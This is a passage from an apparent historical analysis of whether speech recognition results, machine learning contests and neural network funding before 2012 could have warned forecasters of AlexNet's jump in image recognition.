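The second wave started at the University of Toronto. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tested networks on TIMIT with up to eight middle layers, mostly with 2,048 units per layer. They pre-trained the layers one at a time, as Raina and colleagues had done with deep belief networks, and then trained the whole network with backpropagation. They also used a graphics card, on which a pass of backpropagation through the data took about 13 minutes.

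Their best network had a phone error rate of 23.0% on sentences from 24 new speakers. The best earlier result they listed was 24.4%, so the network made about 6% fewer errors. Adding a second layer helped considerably, but going beyond four layers made little difference.

The Toronto result on TIMIT was weak evidence for a breakthrough. Hinton and colleagues report that a team at IBM achieved a similar improvement at about the same time using the best standard techniques. They also warn that gains on TIMIT often fail to carry over to large vocabularies. A forecaster who knew of Robinson's 26.1% could reasonably have seen the Toronto result as the next small improvement in a fifteen-year series.

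The main effect of the TIMIT result was to interest other researchers. Microsoft's researchers found that the network made very different mistakes from the best rival system, which encouraged them to study the network further. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, by Dahl et al., then cut the error rate to 20.5% in 2010, with a method first developed for photographs.

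### Voice search and telephone calls

Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) moved on to a much harder task in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*. They worked with recordings of people using their phones to ask Microsoft's Bing for businesses and places, with music, other voices and traffic in the background. The vocabulary had 65,000 words, and the training set was 24 hours of speech. Dahl was a Toronto student interning at Microsoft.

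The Gaussian mixture system got 63.8% of the test queries completely right, and the network got 69.6%, which is 16% fewer errors. Microsoft's own speech group had tuned that mixture system with one of the best training methods available. Another mixture system, trained with a more basic method on 2,100 hours of speech, got only 62.9% right.

The biggest change from the 1990s was that Dahl and his co-authors gave the network one output for each of 761 groups of similar context-dependent states. On a separate set of queries they used to tune the system, a network with three middle layers got 64.2% right with context-independent outputs and 69.6% with context-dependent ones. Going from one layer to five added only about two points. A network with a single middle layer and no pre-training, a design familiar in 1990, got 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for the best mixtures.

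That last figure is good evidence for the "too early" view of the revivals. An old-fashioned network could beat a strong recogniser once it was large enough and had the right outputs. Training the best system took about four days on one graphics card and would have taken about four months on the processor alone.

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) applied the same method to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. They trained on 309 hours of speech and used 9,304 context-dependent states. Because Switchboard was a standard benchmark, other groups could check how good the baseline was. Hinton and colleagues describe the steps from the old system to the new one.

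| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one middle layer, one slice at a time | 29.4% |
| Same, with five neighbouring slices on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven middle layers | 19.6% |
| Seven layers, with more accurate labels | 18.6% |
| Same, keeping only a third of the weights | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker, several systems combined | 18.6% |

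The final network made about a third fewer word errors than mixture models trained on the same speech. It also matched a complex combination of systems that was trained on nearly seven times as much data and adapted to each speaker.

Depth mattered far more here than in voice search. The two networks had the same number of weights, about 45 million, and took in the same slices, but the error rate was 25.7% with one layer and 19.6% with seven, a drop of almost a quarter. Training the layers one at a time beforehand lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, so the network's success did not depend on a trick that might work only for speech.

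### What the four groups had found, and when

The article by Hinton and colleagues presents the shared views of researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google. It appeared in November 2012, a month after AlexNet won, so it cannot itself count as a warning, but most of the results it collects are older.

| Group | Task | Hours of training speech | Error rate, mixtures → network | Reduction | Reported |
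|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | TIMIT phones | Not given | 24.4% → 23.0% | 6% | 2009 |
| Microsoft, with Toronto | Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 | 36.2% → 30.4% | 16% | 2011 |
| Microsoft | Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% → 18.5% | 32% | 2011 |
| IBM | Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% → 17.5% | 7% | Probably February 2011 |
| Google | Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% → 12.3% | 23% | 2012 (late) |
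| Google | YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% → 47.6% | 9% | 2012 (late) |

The IBM date may be wrong, because the article cites an IBM technical report from February 2011 but gives it the number of a Toronto report on another subject. Google's mixtures for Voice Input were trained on much more speech than the network was, which makes the 23% more impressive, but a forecaster at the end of 2011 could not have known about that result.

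At a workshop in 2011, three Google researchers described how to run a speech network faster on ordinary processors, cutting the time needed to recognise one second of speech from 1.6 seconds to 0.21. Live dictation needs a recogniser that keeps up with the speaker, so they seem to have wanted to put a network into a product. This is only a hint, however, because researchers also speed up programs that never leave the laboratory.

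### How the waves compare

The table compares the evidence that was available at about the three dates used for the other signals.

| | Late 1980s | Mid-1990s | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Three consonants | 1,000 to 20,000 words | 65,000 words in voice search |
| Reduction in errors | 76% | 28% on a simple system; about 20% when blended with a strong one | 6% to 32% |
| Strength of the baseline | The team's own, with different measurements of the sound | Mostly simple; the strong one beat the network on its own | Strong, and tuned by leading speech groups |
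| Groups with good results | Several, alongside some failures | At least three | Three, with close ties |
| Use in products | Intel's small word recogniser, which matched templates | Abbot, as a demonstration program | None reported |

Error reductions alone would have been misleading, because the largest came from the easiest task. Even the 16% reduction in voice search was no better than the blended version of Decipher had achieved almost twenty years earlier. Only the Switchboard result was clearly outside the earlier range for networks tested against strong recognisers.

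The number of groups does not distinguish the waves either, and the groups of the 1990s were, if anything, more independent of one another. Dahl, one of several Toronto students who worked with company speech groups, took the Toronto method to Microsoft as an intern, and IBM's researchers had published with Hinton's students by 2011. Because these groups were repeating the same method, their results are good evidence that it worked, but not that several people had discovered it separately. Lee, Pham and colleagues (2009), in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, got very good results on several audio tasks at Stanford with a related method, but they did not build a full speech recogniser.

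Products, if they were a signal at all, would have made an earlier revival look more promising than the deep learning work. Cambridge University's *AbbotDemo mini-FAQ* offered the public a recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary, and the papers of 2009 to 2011 report nothing comparable.

This leaves the baseline as the main difference, along with the size of the vocabulary. People had raised the issue of baselines long before, so this difference was not just found in hindsight. Feynman had asked the DARPA panels about rival techniques in 1987, and Waibel and his co-authors wrote that neural networks needed better comparisons before anyone could consider them a real alternative. Someone applying that standard would have found Switchboard impressive, unlike most of the speech results of the 1990s.

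### Did success in speech imply success in vision?

Speech and vision systems both relied on hand-designed features before deep learning, and the Fisher vectors in Oxford's 2012 entry were even built on a Gaussian mixture. Researchers in both fields had spent many years improving their systems, so a neural network that beat a well-tuned speech recogniser made it harder to believe that well-tuned vision systems would stay ahead.

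The training method and hardware carried over directly to vision. Speech researchers trained their networks with backpropagation on Nvidia cards, and by 2011 they had trained a network three-quarters the size of AlexNet. A 2010 workshop paper from Microsoft also found that the voice search network needed more labelled data. Another 24 hours of labelled speech raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 71.7%, while a moderate amount of extra unlabelled speech raised it only to 69.8%. ImageNet gave vision researchers a large amount of labelled data.

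The speech result most relevant to vision came at the end of 2011. *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the usual hand-designed improvements to the measurements still helped. One of these rescales the frequencies for each speaker to allow for the length of the throat and mouth. It helped networks with one middle layer more than deep ones, and Hinton and colleagues think this is because deep networks learn suitable features in their lower layers. Something similar would later happen to hand-designed features in vision. But this was a technical paper at a speech conference in December, so hardly anyone in vision could have read it before the cut-off date.

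There were also good reasons to doubt that the success in speech would carry over to vision. Speech researchers had far more labelled examples. Switchboard's 309 hours contain about 111 million slices of audio, compared with 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet contest. Researchers also didn't have to label the slices by hand, because an existing recogniser could match a typed transcript to the sound and mark the state of every slice. Vision had no equivalent, so Li's group needed 49,000 workers to label its photographs.

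The speech networks also had much smaller inputs than AlexNet. The voice search network took in 429 numbers (11 slices of 39), while AlexNet took in 150,528. A vision network had to be convolutional to handle inputs that large, but the speech networks that did well on large vocabularies by 2011 were not convolutional. Their success was therefore evidence for depth and backpropagation, but it was little evidence of whether a large convolutional network would work on photographs.

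The task was also easier for networks in speech, because they replaced only one component of a working recogniser and the hidden Markov model still handled variations in timing. A speech group could try a network without giving up its dictionary, language model or search program. In vision, a network had to handle variations in position, size, lighting and viewpoint by itself, and it replaced most of the existing system. Vision researchers therefore had less reason to try one, and would lose more of their existing work if it succeeded.

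On balance, the Switchboard result should have made a jump in image recognition seem noticeably more likely, because it removed a general reason for doubt. Until then, one could say that neural networks had never clearly beaten the best rival method on a large, realistic task that many groups had worked on. The result was weaker evidence that networks would soon replace other methods across vision, since they had not yet done so in speech. As late as November 2012, Hinton and colleagues wrote that most current speech recognisers used Gaussian mixtures.

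### Other fields

Backgammon shows that a method's success in one field can be a poor guide to its success in another. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon by having it play against itself, and it came close to the level of the best human players. The same learning method and kind of hardware could be used for other board games, but networks did not beat the best Go players until 2016, and the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on fast search and hand-designed rules for judging positions.

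By 2011 networks were also doing well in language processing. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury mention excellent results from recurrent networks in language modelling (predicting the next word), starting in 2010. Ronan Collobert and colleagues had also used one general design for several standard tasks, such as finding names in a text, and came close to the best specialised systems. Their networks relied little on features that experts had spent years designing, a change that had also begun in speech recognition.

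But a forecaster would not have learned much from the number of fields in which neural networks worked. In the mid-1990s, they could recognise speech, read cheques and play excellent backgammon, a list at least as varied as speech, digits and language in 2011.

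## Did competition results give a warning?

The speech results were hard to judge because they depended heavily on the strength of the rival system. Open contests reduce that problem because each method's supporters prepare its entry. From 2009 to 2011, neural networks won several contests in reading handwriting and traffic signs, some by wide margins, but they did not win the main contests in recognising everyday objects. A forecaster's conclusion therefore depended on which contests they followed.

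### Why hidden test data matters

Researchers who test their own method on public data can check the test score after every change. Suppose they try 20 versions of a program, all with a true error rate of 5%, on 1,000 test examples. Chance alone makes the measured rates vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will have a measured error rate of about 3.7% on average. A paper reporting that score would appear to show a one-quarter reduction in errors, even though the true error rate had not changed. Real versions make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Competition organisers can greatly limit it by keeping the answers secret and accepting only a few entries.

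A private test can also be too easy. Wilson (1992), in *Effectiveness of Feature and Classifier Algorithms in Character Recognition Systems*, reports that the first character reader at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was 94% accurate when researchers trained and tested it on 1,024 characters. As they added more, including harder ones, accuracy fell as low as 85% and began to recover only at around 10,000 characters.

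Contests also record losing results, which researchers who test their networks privately may never publish. But a contest can compare only the methods that people enter. Hiding the test answers also doesn't stop a program from exploiting quirks that the test set shares with the training set. For example, Yuille and Liu note that a program could easily find the fish in Caltech-101 because they were the only objects with water behind them.

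### The Santa Fe contest

In the early 1990s, the Santa Fe Institute ran a contest to predict how series of measurements would continue. Its organisers, Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993), wrote that unreliable results had held back new techniques such as neural networks, and that these techniques were difficult to compare with mature methods. In one task, entrants received 1,000 measurements of the brightness of a chaotically pulsing laser and had to predict the next 100, without being told what the numbers measured.

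A neural network won. Wan (1994), in *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines*, describes the design, which is equivalent to Waibel's time-delay network for speech. It predicted one value from the values before it, then used its own predictions as input to go further. The score was

(1 / σ²N) Σ (y − ŷ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction, N the number of predictions and σ² the variance of the true values. Always guessing the average scores 1, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The winning entry scored 0.027, compared with about 0.08 for the runner-up, which used simple linear models of similar stretches of the series.

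However, the network produced only part of the entry. Its predictions deteriorated after about 75 steps, so Wan filled in the other 25 with a similar stretch copied from the training data. The network's own 100 predictions scored 0.055, which was still the best. When Wan later started the same network at four other points in the series, its scores ranged from 0.023 to 0.49. The network had 1,105 adjustable weights for 1,000 measurements, which Wan acknowledged would probably alarm a statistician.

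Other neural networks had entered and lost, so the result was better evidence for this design than for neural networks in general. Wan also briefly tried it on a computer-generated series from the contest, with discouraging results. In a later contest of the same kind at K.U. Leuven in Belgium, the winner among 17 entries predicted each value from the most similar earlier stretches of the series. A forecaster in 1995 would have been wrong to expect much progress in vision because of the laser result, despite its wide margin.

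### Reading census forms

For almost thirty years, staff at the US Census Bureau had heard that machines would soon read handwriting, so in 1992 the Bureau paid NIST to find out whether they could. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports results from 26 organisations in North America and Europe. Participants received more than 300,000 images of single characters that they could use for training, and later about 85,000 unseen test images. Nobody supervised them while they ran the test.

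Census field workers had filled in the training forms, but high-school students filled in the test forms as a short exercise in class. Most participants found the students' writing harder to read. The change of writers made the test more realistic than a normal contest, because in real use the next batch of forms may come from different people.

| System | Errors on digits | Errors on capitals | Errors on small letters |
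|---|---|---|---|
| OCR Systems | 1.6% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| AT&T Bell Labs, best entry on digits | 3.2% | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| AEG | 3.4% | 3.7% | 12.7% |
| IBM | 3.5% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| AT&T Bell Labs, second entry | 3.7% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| University of Bologna | 4.4% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

OCR Systems, a Pennsylvania company, practically matched human accuracy on digits, where a person made mistakes on about 1.5%, and it had half as many errors as the runner-up. But it was well behind AEG on capital letters and only slightly ahead of AT&T on small letters. The tasks were very similar, with the same kind of writers and forms, yet the huge lead on digits didn't carry over to letters. That is a good reason to be careful about inferring success on photographs from success on digits.

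Wilson compared eleven of the systems by method, leaving out OCR Systems and several other top scorers. He reported error rates on digits of 3.7% to 4.8% for systems that used neural networks, alone or with hand-designed features, and 4.4% to 5.1% for statistical systems. Each figure had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the two groups overlapped. He concluded that neural networks had "not yet demonstrated a clear superiority". The best of the eleven was AT&T's second entry, in which each unit received input from part of the character, as in a convolutional network.

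It was surprising that such different methods did about equally well. One possible explanation came from a formula for the error on new examples:

E(test) ≈ E(training) + 2σ²p / n

Here σ² is the noise in the data, p is the effective number of adjustable parameters, and n is the number of training examples. Most participants had training errors below 0.5%, so nearly all of their test error came from the second term. This term shrinks with more examples or fewer parameters, whether or not the program is a neural network. NIST estimated that its own reader would need far more than the 58,000 digits in the test before extra examples stopped helping. This explanation fits the view that neural networks had too little data in the 1990s, though Wilson also suggested that the features might be the limit, in which case more examples would not help.

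### StatLog

The European Community's StatLog project tested about 23 algorithms on about 22 commercial and industrial problems, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The project partners ran the programs themselves, so this was a comparison rather than a contest. Its advantage was covering a wide range of methods and including every result, good or bad.

Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994), in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, compare methods for classifying images of handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of 4.7%, and quadratic discriminants, which fit one bell curve to each class, had 5.4%. Two kinds of neural network did worse. One that stores typical examples of each class had an error rate of 6.1%, and one trained with backpropagation had 8.0%. According to the book's text, backpropagation slightly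 beat quadratic discriminants, but its own table shows the opposite.

Backpropagation also made more errors than simpler methods on vehicle outlines (20.7% against 15.0% for quadratic discriminants) and satellite pictures (13.9% against 9.4% for nearest neighbours). Nearest neighbours came first on four of the nine image problems and second on two more. The book questions whether backpropagation was worth the extra training effort.

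*Statlog Datasets*, a collection of results on the same problems, warns that dividing the data differently can shift an error rate by several percentage points. That may explain some of the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to explain the gap on digits, because that test set had thousands of examples.

However, StatLog was a poor test of learning from pixels, the ability that made networks useful in 2012. Most of the algorithms could not handle the full 16 by 16 greyscale images of digits, so the project shrank each one to four by four. A convolutional network can't learn useful filters from an image that small. The result was still a fair warning to a bank that wanted a general-purpose classifier.

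### Forecasting sales and prices

Many studies from the 1990s revival concerned business forecasting. In a 1998 review, Monica Adya and Fred Collopy examined 48 studies of neural networks for forecasting and prediction, published between 1988 and 1994. They checked whether each study had built and trained its network properly and had compared it properly with alternatives on new data. Only 11 studies met both criteria.

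Adya and Collopy accepted another eleven studies in which the comparison was sound and the network did well despite problems with how it had been built. Of the 22 accepted studies, 18 supported neural networks. They included the second group because a badly trained network that still wins could probably have done better, while a loss by such a network proves little. This is sensible, but it makes 18 out of 22 look more favourable than it is, because studies with flawed networks were counted only if the network did well. It is more useful for a forecaster to know that 26 of the 48 studies, more than half, were not good enough to count either way.

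The M3 contest, whose results came out in 2000, gave neural network researchers another chance to do well. It used 3,003 series of business and economic data, and the organizers particularly wanted to attract neural network researchers, among others, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that only one took part and that the forecasts did poorly, and it attributes the low interest to the amount of computing that so many series required. *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series* (2000) describes the entry, a program that chose the structure of each network automatically. The best method overall was a simple statistical one with an average error of 13.0%, compared with 13.2% for the next best, a commercial package.

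In 2005, several years after M3, researchers organised a follow-up called NN3, which used 111 of the M3 series and attracted far more interest. *Advances in forecasting with neural networks*, published in 2011, reports 59 submissions. Only one neural network beat a simple standard method that extends the recent trend but gradually flattens it. Many business series have only a few dozen values, so these losses were poor evidence of how neural networks would perform on a task with a million photographs. They do show that listing only the contests neural networks won from 2003 to 2011 would be misleading.

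### What neural networks won from 2003 to 2011

The first win came in a contest on choosing useful measurements, held for the 2003 NIPS conference on machine learning. The organisers supplied five datasets, some with far more measurements than examples, and kept the test labels secret. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang of the University of Toronto won with a method that relied mainly on Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks that fit the data. Their average error was about 7%, against about 9% for the next best team.

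This happened when support vector machines were at their most popular, so it was evidence that researchers had dismissed neural networks too early. But it was weak evidence that the networks would succeed at vision. Only one of the datasets involved images, where the task was to tell a handwritten 4 from a 9, and the networks were small enough to have run in the 1990s.

In 2009 Alex Graves, then at the Technical University of Munich, won three handwriting contests, in Arabic, French and Farsi, with recurrent networks. The Arabic contest involved recognising handwritten names of Tunisian towns. The best rival got about 89% right and his network about 93%, so his network made over a third fewer errors. These networks learned from the pixels without features designed for a particular alphabet, which is why one design could win in several languages. But handwriting is much simpler than a photograph,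 because it has no lighting, depth or background.

The most relevant contest was the German traffic sign benchmark. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum collected more than 50,000 pictures of signs, taken from a moving car, and sorted them into 43 types. The IDSIA team led by Dan Cireşan won the final, at a conference in California in August 2011, with a group of convolutional networks trained on GPUs.

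| Entrant | Signs misidentified |
|---|---|
| IDSIA (convolutional networks) | 0.54% |
| People | 1.16% |
| New York University (convolutional network) | 1.69% |
| Best system without a neural network (random forest) | 3.86% |

IDSIA's networks made a seventh as many errors as the best rival method, a random forest, and fewer than half as many as people did. New York University's team, which included LeCun, also beat the random forest comfortably. Two groups with separate programs had therefore beaten it with neural networks, which is better evidence for the approach than one group winning twice.

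These were real photographs, with shadows, blur and different weather, but in other ways they were easier than ImageNet's. Traffic signs are flat and designed to be easy to tell apart at a glance. One stop sign looks much like another, while chairs come in many shapes. The organisers had already cut out each sign, so a system didn't have to find it in a street scene. The 39,209 training pictures came in sequences of about 30 frames of the same sign, so they showed only about 1,300 individual signs.

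### The main vision contests

PASCAL VOC, the best-known contest in object recognition, started in 2005 and covered twenty kinds of everyday object, such as cars, cats and chairs. Yuille and Liu recall that it was the main challenge for both recognising and finding objects until ImageNet. Its photographs were much closer to ImageNet's than traffic signs were. Hand-designed features led throughout this period, and deformable part models were the leading method for finding objects. Yuille and Liu also describe vision researchers as fairly sceptical of deep networks until AlexNet, and the PASCAL results gave those researchers no reason to change their minds.

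Hand-designed features also won both early ImageNet contests. In 2010 a joint team from the electronics company NEC and the University of Illinois won with a top-5 error of 28.2% (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, 2020). In 2011 Xerox's European research centre won with Fisher vectors and an error rate of 25.8%.

| Year | Winner | Error | Runner-up | Error | Winner's lead |
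|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and Illinois | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% | 5.4 points |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Amsterdam | 31.0% | 5.2 points |

The 2011 winner left plenty of room for improvement. When AI Impacts had five people try the task without much practice, their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, so the winner was about as good as the worst of them. But nobody had entered a deep neural network, so the results gave no sign that one would provide the improvement.

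### How many years of progress was AlexNet worth?

One way to judge the size of a jump is to estimate how long the field would have taken to get there at its previous pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does this using AlexNet's 16.4% error rate and gets 3, 4 or 6 years, depending on how error is measured.

The simplest measure is the lowest error rate each year, which fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by another 9.4 points with AlexNet in 2012. At the earlier pace, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of that pace.

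However, some percentage points are harder to gain than others. Cutting the error from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, which requires eliminating half the remaining mistakes. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the error counts as the same amount of progress. The third measure, the reciprocal of the error, is the average number of pictures per mistake, and it gives even more weight to improvements at low error rates. It rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 with AlexNet.

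| Measure | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to AlexNet | Years at the earlier pace | Jump, after subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | About 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error (in halvings) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | About 4 years |
| Pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | About 6 years |

AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet falls short on all three measures. But AI Impacts also calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous", because there were only two scores before AlexNet. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the scores fit a steady trend equally well on all three scales. A third score would have helped show which scale was right and how much the results normally varied.

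The apparent pace of improvement depended heavily on which teams entered. Without the team from NEC and Illinois, the best error in 2010 would have been Xerox's 33.6%. The improvement over the next year would then have been 7.8 points, putting AlexNet only about two or three months ahead of that trend. If Xerox had instead stayed out of the 2011 contest, the best error would have risen from 28.2% to 31.0%, leaving no progress to extrapolate. The organisers also changed some of the categories between contests, so the scores do not come from exactly the same test.

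The figure of "3 to 6 years" is therefore hard to take very seriously, although the arithmetic is correct. The lead over the same year's runner-up is a better measure because it doesn't depend on a trend. The winners of 2010 and 2011 made about a sixth fewer errors than the runners-up, and AlexNet made over a third fewer. AlexNet's lead was clearly unusual by this measure, but only about twice as large as a normal one.

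The ambiguity made much less difference to a forecast for the next contest. Extending the trend by one year gives a 2012 error of 23.4% with the first measure, 23.6% with the second and 23.8% with the third. The projected date for reaching 16.4% varies more, from 2015 to 2018 depending on the measure.

### Which contest results distinguished 2011?

No comparable contest seems to have existed by 1988, when DARPA's panels complained that few people had rigorously compared neural networks with anything else. The years up to 2011 are therefore better compared with the early 1990s.

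| Contest or comparison | Neural network's errors compared with the best rival method | Similarity to photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe laser, early 1990s | About two-thirds fewer | None |
| Census digits, 1992 (Wilson's eleven systems) | 16% fewer | Low |
| StatLog digits, 1994 | 30% more | Low |
| NIPS feature selection, 2003 | About a quarter fewer | Very low |
| Arabic handwriting, 2009 | Over a third fewer | Low |
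| Traffic signs, 2011 | 86% fewer | Moderate |
| ImageNet, 2010 and 2011 | No deep network entered | The task itself |

Neural networks won more contests in the later period, but the number of wins is a poor signal. It depends on how many contests people hold and how many of them neural network researchers choose to enter. It also depends on which wins the person counting has heard of. The winners of the handwriting and traffic sign contests had good reason to publicise their wins, and few people in computer vision would have heard about NN3.

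A wide margin is more informative, but it isn't enough by itself. The laser forecast beat its closest rival by a larger relative margin than AlexNet did, and OCR Systems halved the runner-up's errors on digits. Neither result was followed by a field-wide change in methods, so treating any wide margin as a warning would have produced at least one false alarm in the 1990s.

Judging contests by their prestige would have misled an observer. PASCAL and ImageNet were harder, better known and closer to the eventual breakthrough than any contest neural networks had won. They were the right places to look for proof that a method worked on photographs, but they could not provide early evidence about a method nobody had entered.

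The margin did change on image tasks where the network learned from pixels. Convolutional networks were slightly ahead of the statistical systems in Wilson's comparison, and far ahead of other methods on traffic signs. The organisers of both tests had also measured how well people did, which gave a natural standard for how good was good enough. AT&T's networks made more than twice as many mistakes as a person on the census digits, while IDSIA's made fewer than half as many as people on traffic signs. A forecaster could have applied this standard in August 2011.

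This is probably the best warning that contests gave, but it rests mainly on one result, and human accuracy is an imperfect standard. OCR Systems nearly matched human accuracy on digits in 1992 but was no better than several rivals at reading letters. The teams that were winning on ImageNet did not enter the traffic sign contest, so the random forest may have been weaker than the best possible system using hand-designed features. The contest also did not test whether what a network learned from signs would help with other tasks, so the result was better evidence for a jump on ImageNet than for a change across computer vision.

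A forecaster who followed only PASCAL and ImageNet would have seen none of this. In December 2011 they would have expected another hand-designed system to win ImageNet in 2012, most likely an improved version of the Fisher vectors that Xerox had used, with an error rate of about 23% or 24%. They would not have considered neural networks. This forecast was a little optimistic even for hand-designed features, because the best of them in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Someone who also knew about the traffic sign results would have had good reason to predict that hand-designed features would win again unless somebody entered a large convolutional network.

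## Did hiring, start-ups and funding give a warning?

Companies and funding agencies were more likely than most vision researchers to notice early results such as a traffic sign contest, because they pay people to spot promising technology and often hear about results before publication. But their spending and hiring would not have been a reliable guide for a forecaster in 2011, because they had invested in neural networks on a much larger scale in the late 1980s, and that revival failed.

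### The boom of the late 1980s

By early 1989, more than 100 companies were working on neural networks. A February 1989 article reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives* names IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments, NEC and Fujitsu among the large firms doing research. Johnson, in *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S*, describes dozens of small companies competing for investors' money. Customers could already buy programs for predicting the stock market.

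People moved into the field just as quickly. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT used published abstracts to estimate that the number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Pennisi reports in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that courses and doctoral programmes at places such as Caltech had to turn graduate students away.

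Many of the start-ups sold tools for building neural networks rather than networks that did a particular job. Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer (HNC), in San Diego, made circuit boards that customers plugged into a personal computer to simulate networks. Nestor, in Rhode Island, sold simulation software but had also developed several systems for specific tasks, including checking signatures, screening mortgage applications and recognising 11 types of aircraft. Popular Science mentions much broader promises, such as self-navigating tanks, missiles that chase their targets, and computers that would trade bonds.

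The company counts are rough, but even the lowest indicates a boom. They are rough because a company "working on neural networks" could be wholly devoted to them or have just one engineer exploring them. The San Diego conference in June 1987 had 25 vendors, and one estimate put the number worldwide at about 300 by December 1990. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Feb. 15, 1988*, a recent summary of a Computerworld article, refers to hundreds of new companies founded by early 1988. That is probably too many, since Popular Science gave a figure of just over 100 a year later, and that included the computer giants.

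### How much of the $400 million did DARPA spend?

DARPA's 1988 study led to a proposal for a neural network programme costing about $400 million over eight years ($390 million in the version presented at a conference that summer). The proposal was less than an independent endorsement of neural networks, because the study's advisers were meant to plan a programme from the start. Jasper Lupo had asked them in 1987 to define a DARPA initiative in the field, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The trade press reported that Bernard Widrow, the study's director, had wanted to ask for five times as much money. Lupo told the conference that the technology was more important than the atom bomb.

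DARPA's management approved $33 million. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that the agency would spend this over 17 months and then decide whether to continue. A report from the following year gives the period as 28 months, and The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* describes a two-year "seed grant" programme.

| | Total | Duration | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $390 million | 8 years | $49 million |
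| First stage, by the 1988 account | $33 million | 17 months | $23 million |
| First stage, by the 1989 account | $33 million | 28 months | $14 million |

DARPA therefore started at between 30% and 50% of the proposed rate, but the programme lasted as long as its planners had hoped. According to Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, successes in the first two years led to a full programme, and DARPA's support ran for eight years in all. They don't give total spending. If spending had stayed at its initial rate, it would have totalled between $113 million and $186 million, less than half of the proposal. The real figure could be higher, because a full programme usually costs more than a trial.

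The purpose of the first stage is at least as informative as its size. In 1989 DARPA was paying to find out whether neural networks worked, so a forecaster who took the money as a sign that they did would have misread it. One of the stage's three goals was to compare neural networks with conventional methods on problems such as continuous speech and recognising military targets. Feynman had asked for this comparison, and the panels had found it missing. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, called the programme a gamble. He explained that small networks did poorly on small problems. The hope, which AlexNet later fulfilled, was that large networks would do well on large ones, but he said the theory was not good enough to support this.

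By 1989, most of the main American agencies that funded research, including DARPA, had neural network programmes, as did the European Community and several European governments. West Germany had the largest national programme in Europe. The agencies were all reacting to the same few results and the same conferences, so the breadth of funding is weaker evidence for the boom than it looks.

### What happened to the market in the 1990s?

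The publicity faded in the early 1990s, but business forecasters stayed optimistic. According to Tech Monitor, the Californian company Market Intelligence Research expected combined sales of neural networks and fuzzy logic to grow from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion by 1998. Fuzzy logic is a method of controlling machines with rules that can be partly true. The company expected neural network sales to grow by 46% a year and fuzzy logic sales by 76%.

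Readers at the time could have worked out that the company's growth rates contradicted its prediction that neural networks would regain first place around the middle of the decade. The company put the neural network and fuzzy logic markets at roughly equal size in 1991, about $150 million each. Seven years of growth would take neural networks to $2.1 billion at 46% a year and fuzzy logic to $7.8 billion at 76%. These do add up to about $10 billion, but fuzzy logic would then be almost four times as big as neural networks.

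A more useful figure in the same report is the 90% share of current sales that came from development tools and custom applications. Most customers were paying for tools to try the technology, or for someone to try it for them, rather than for a finished product that contained a neural network. Such sales can grow quickly while people are curious, whether or not the trials succeed.

By 1994 there was some evidence that the trials were not making much money. *Neural Network Patents* (Aharonian, 1994) lists 557 patents but reports no sign of companies suing one another over them or exchanging licences. Aharonian inferred that hardly anybody was earning much from neural networks, except by selling software. The lack of reports is not proof, since companies can license patents without telling the trade journals. But it is a better kind of evidence than a market forecast, because it concerns what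 firms did with their patents.

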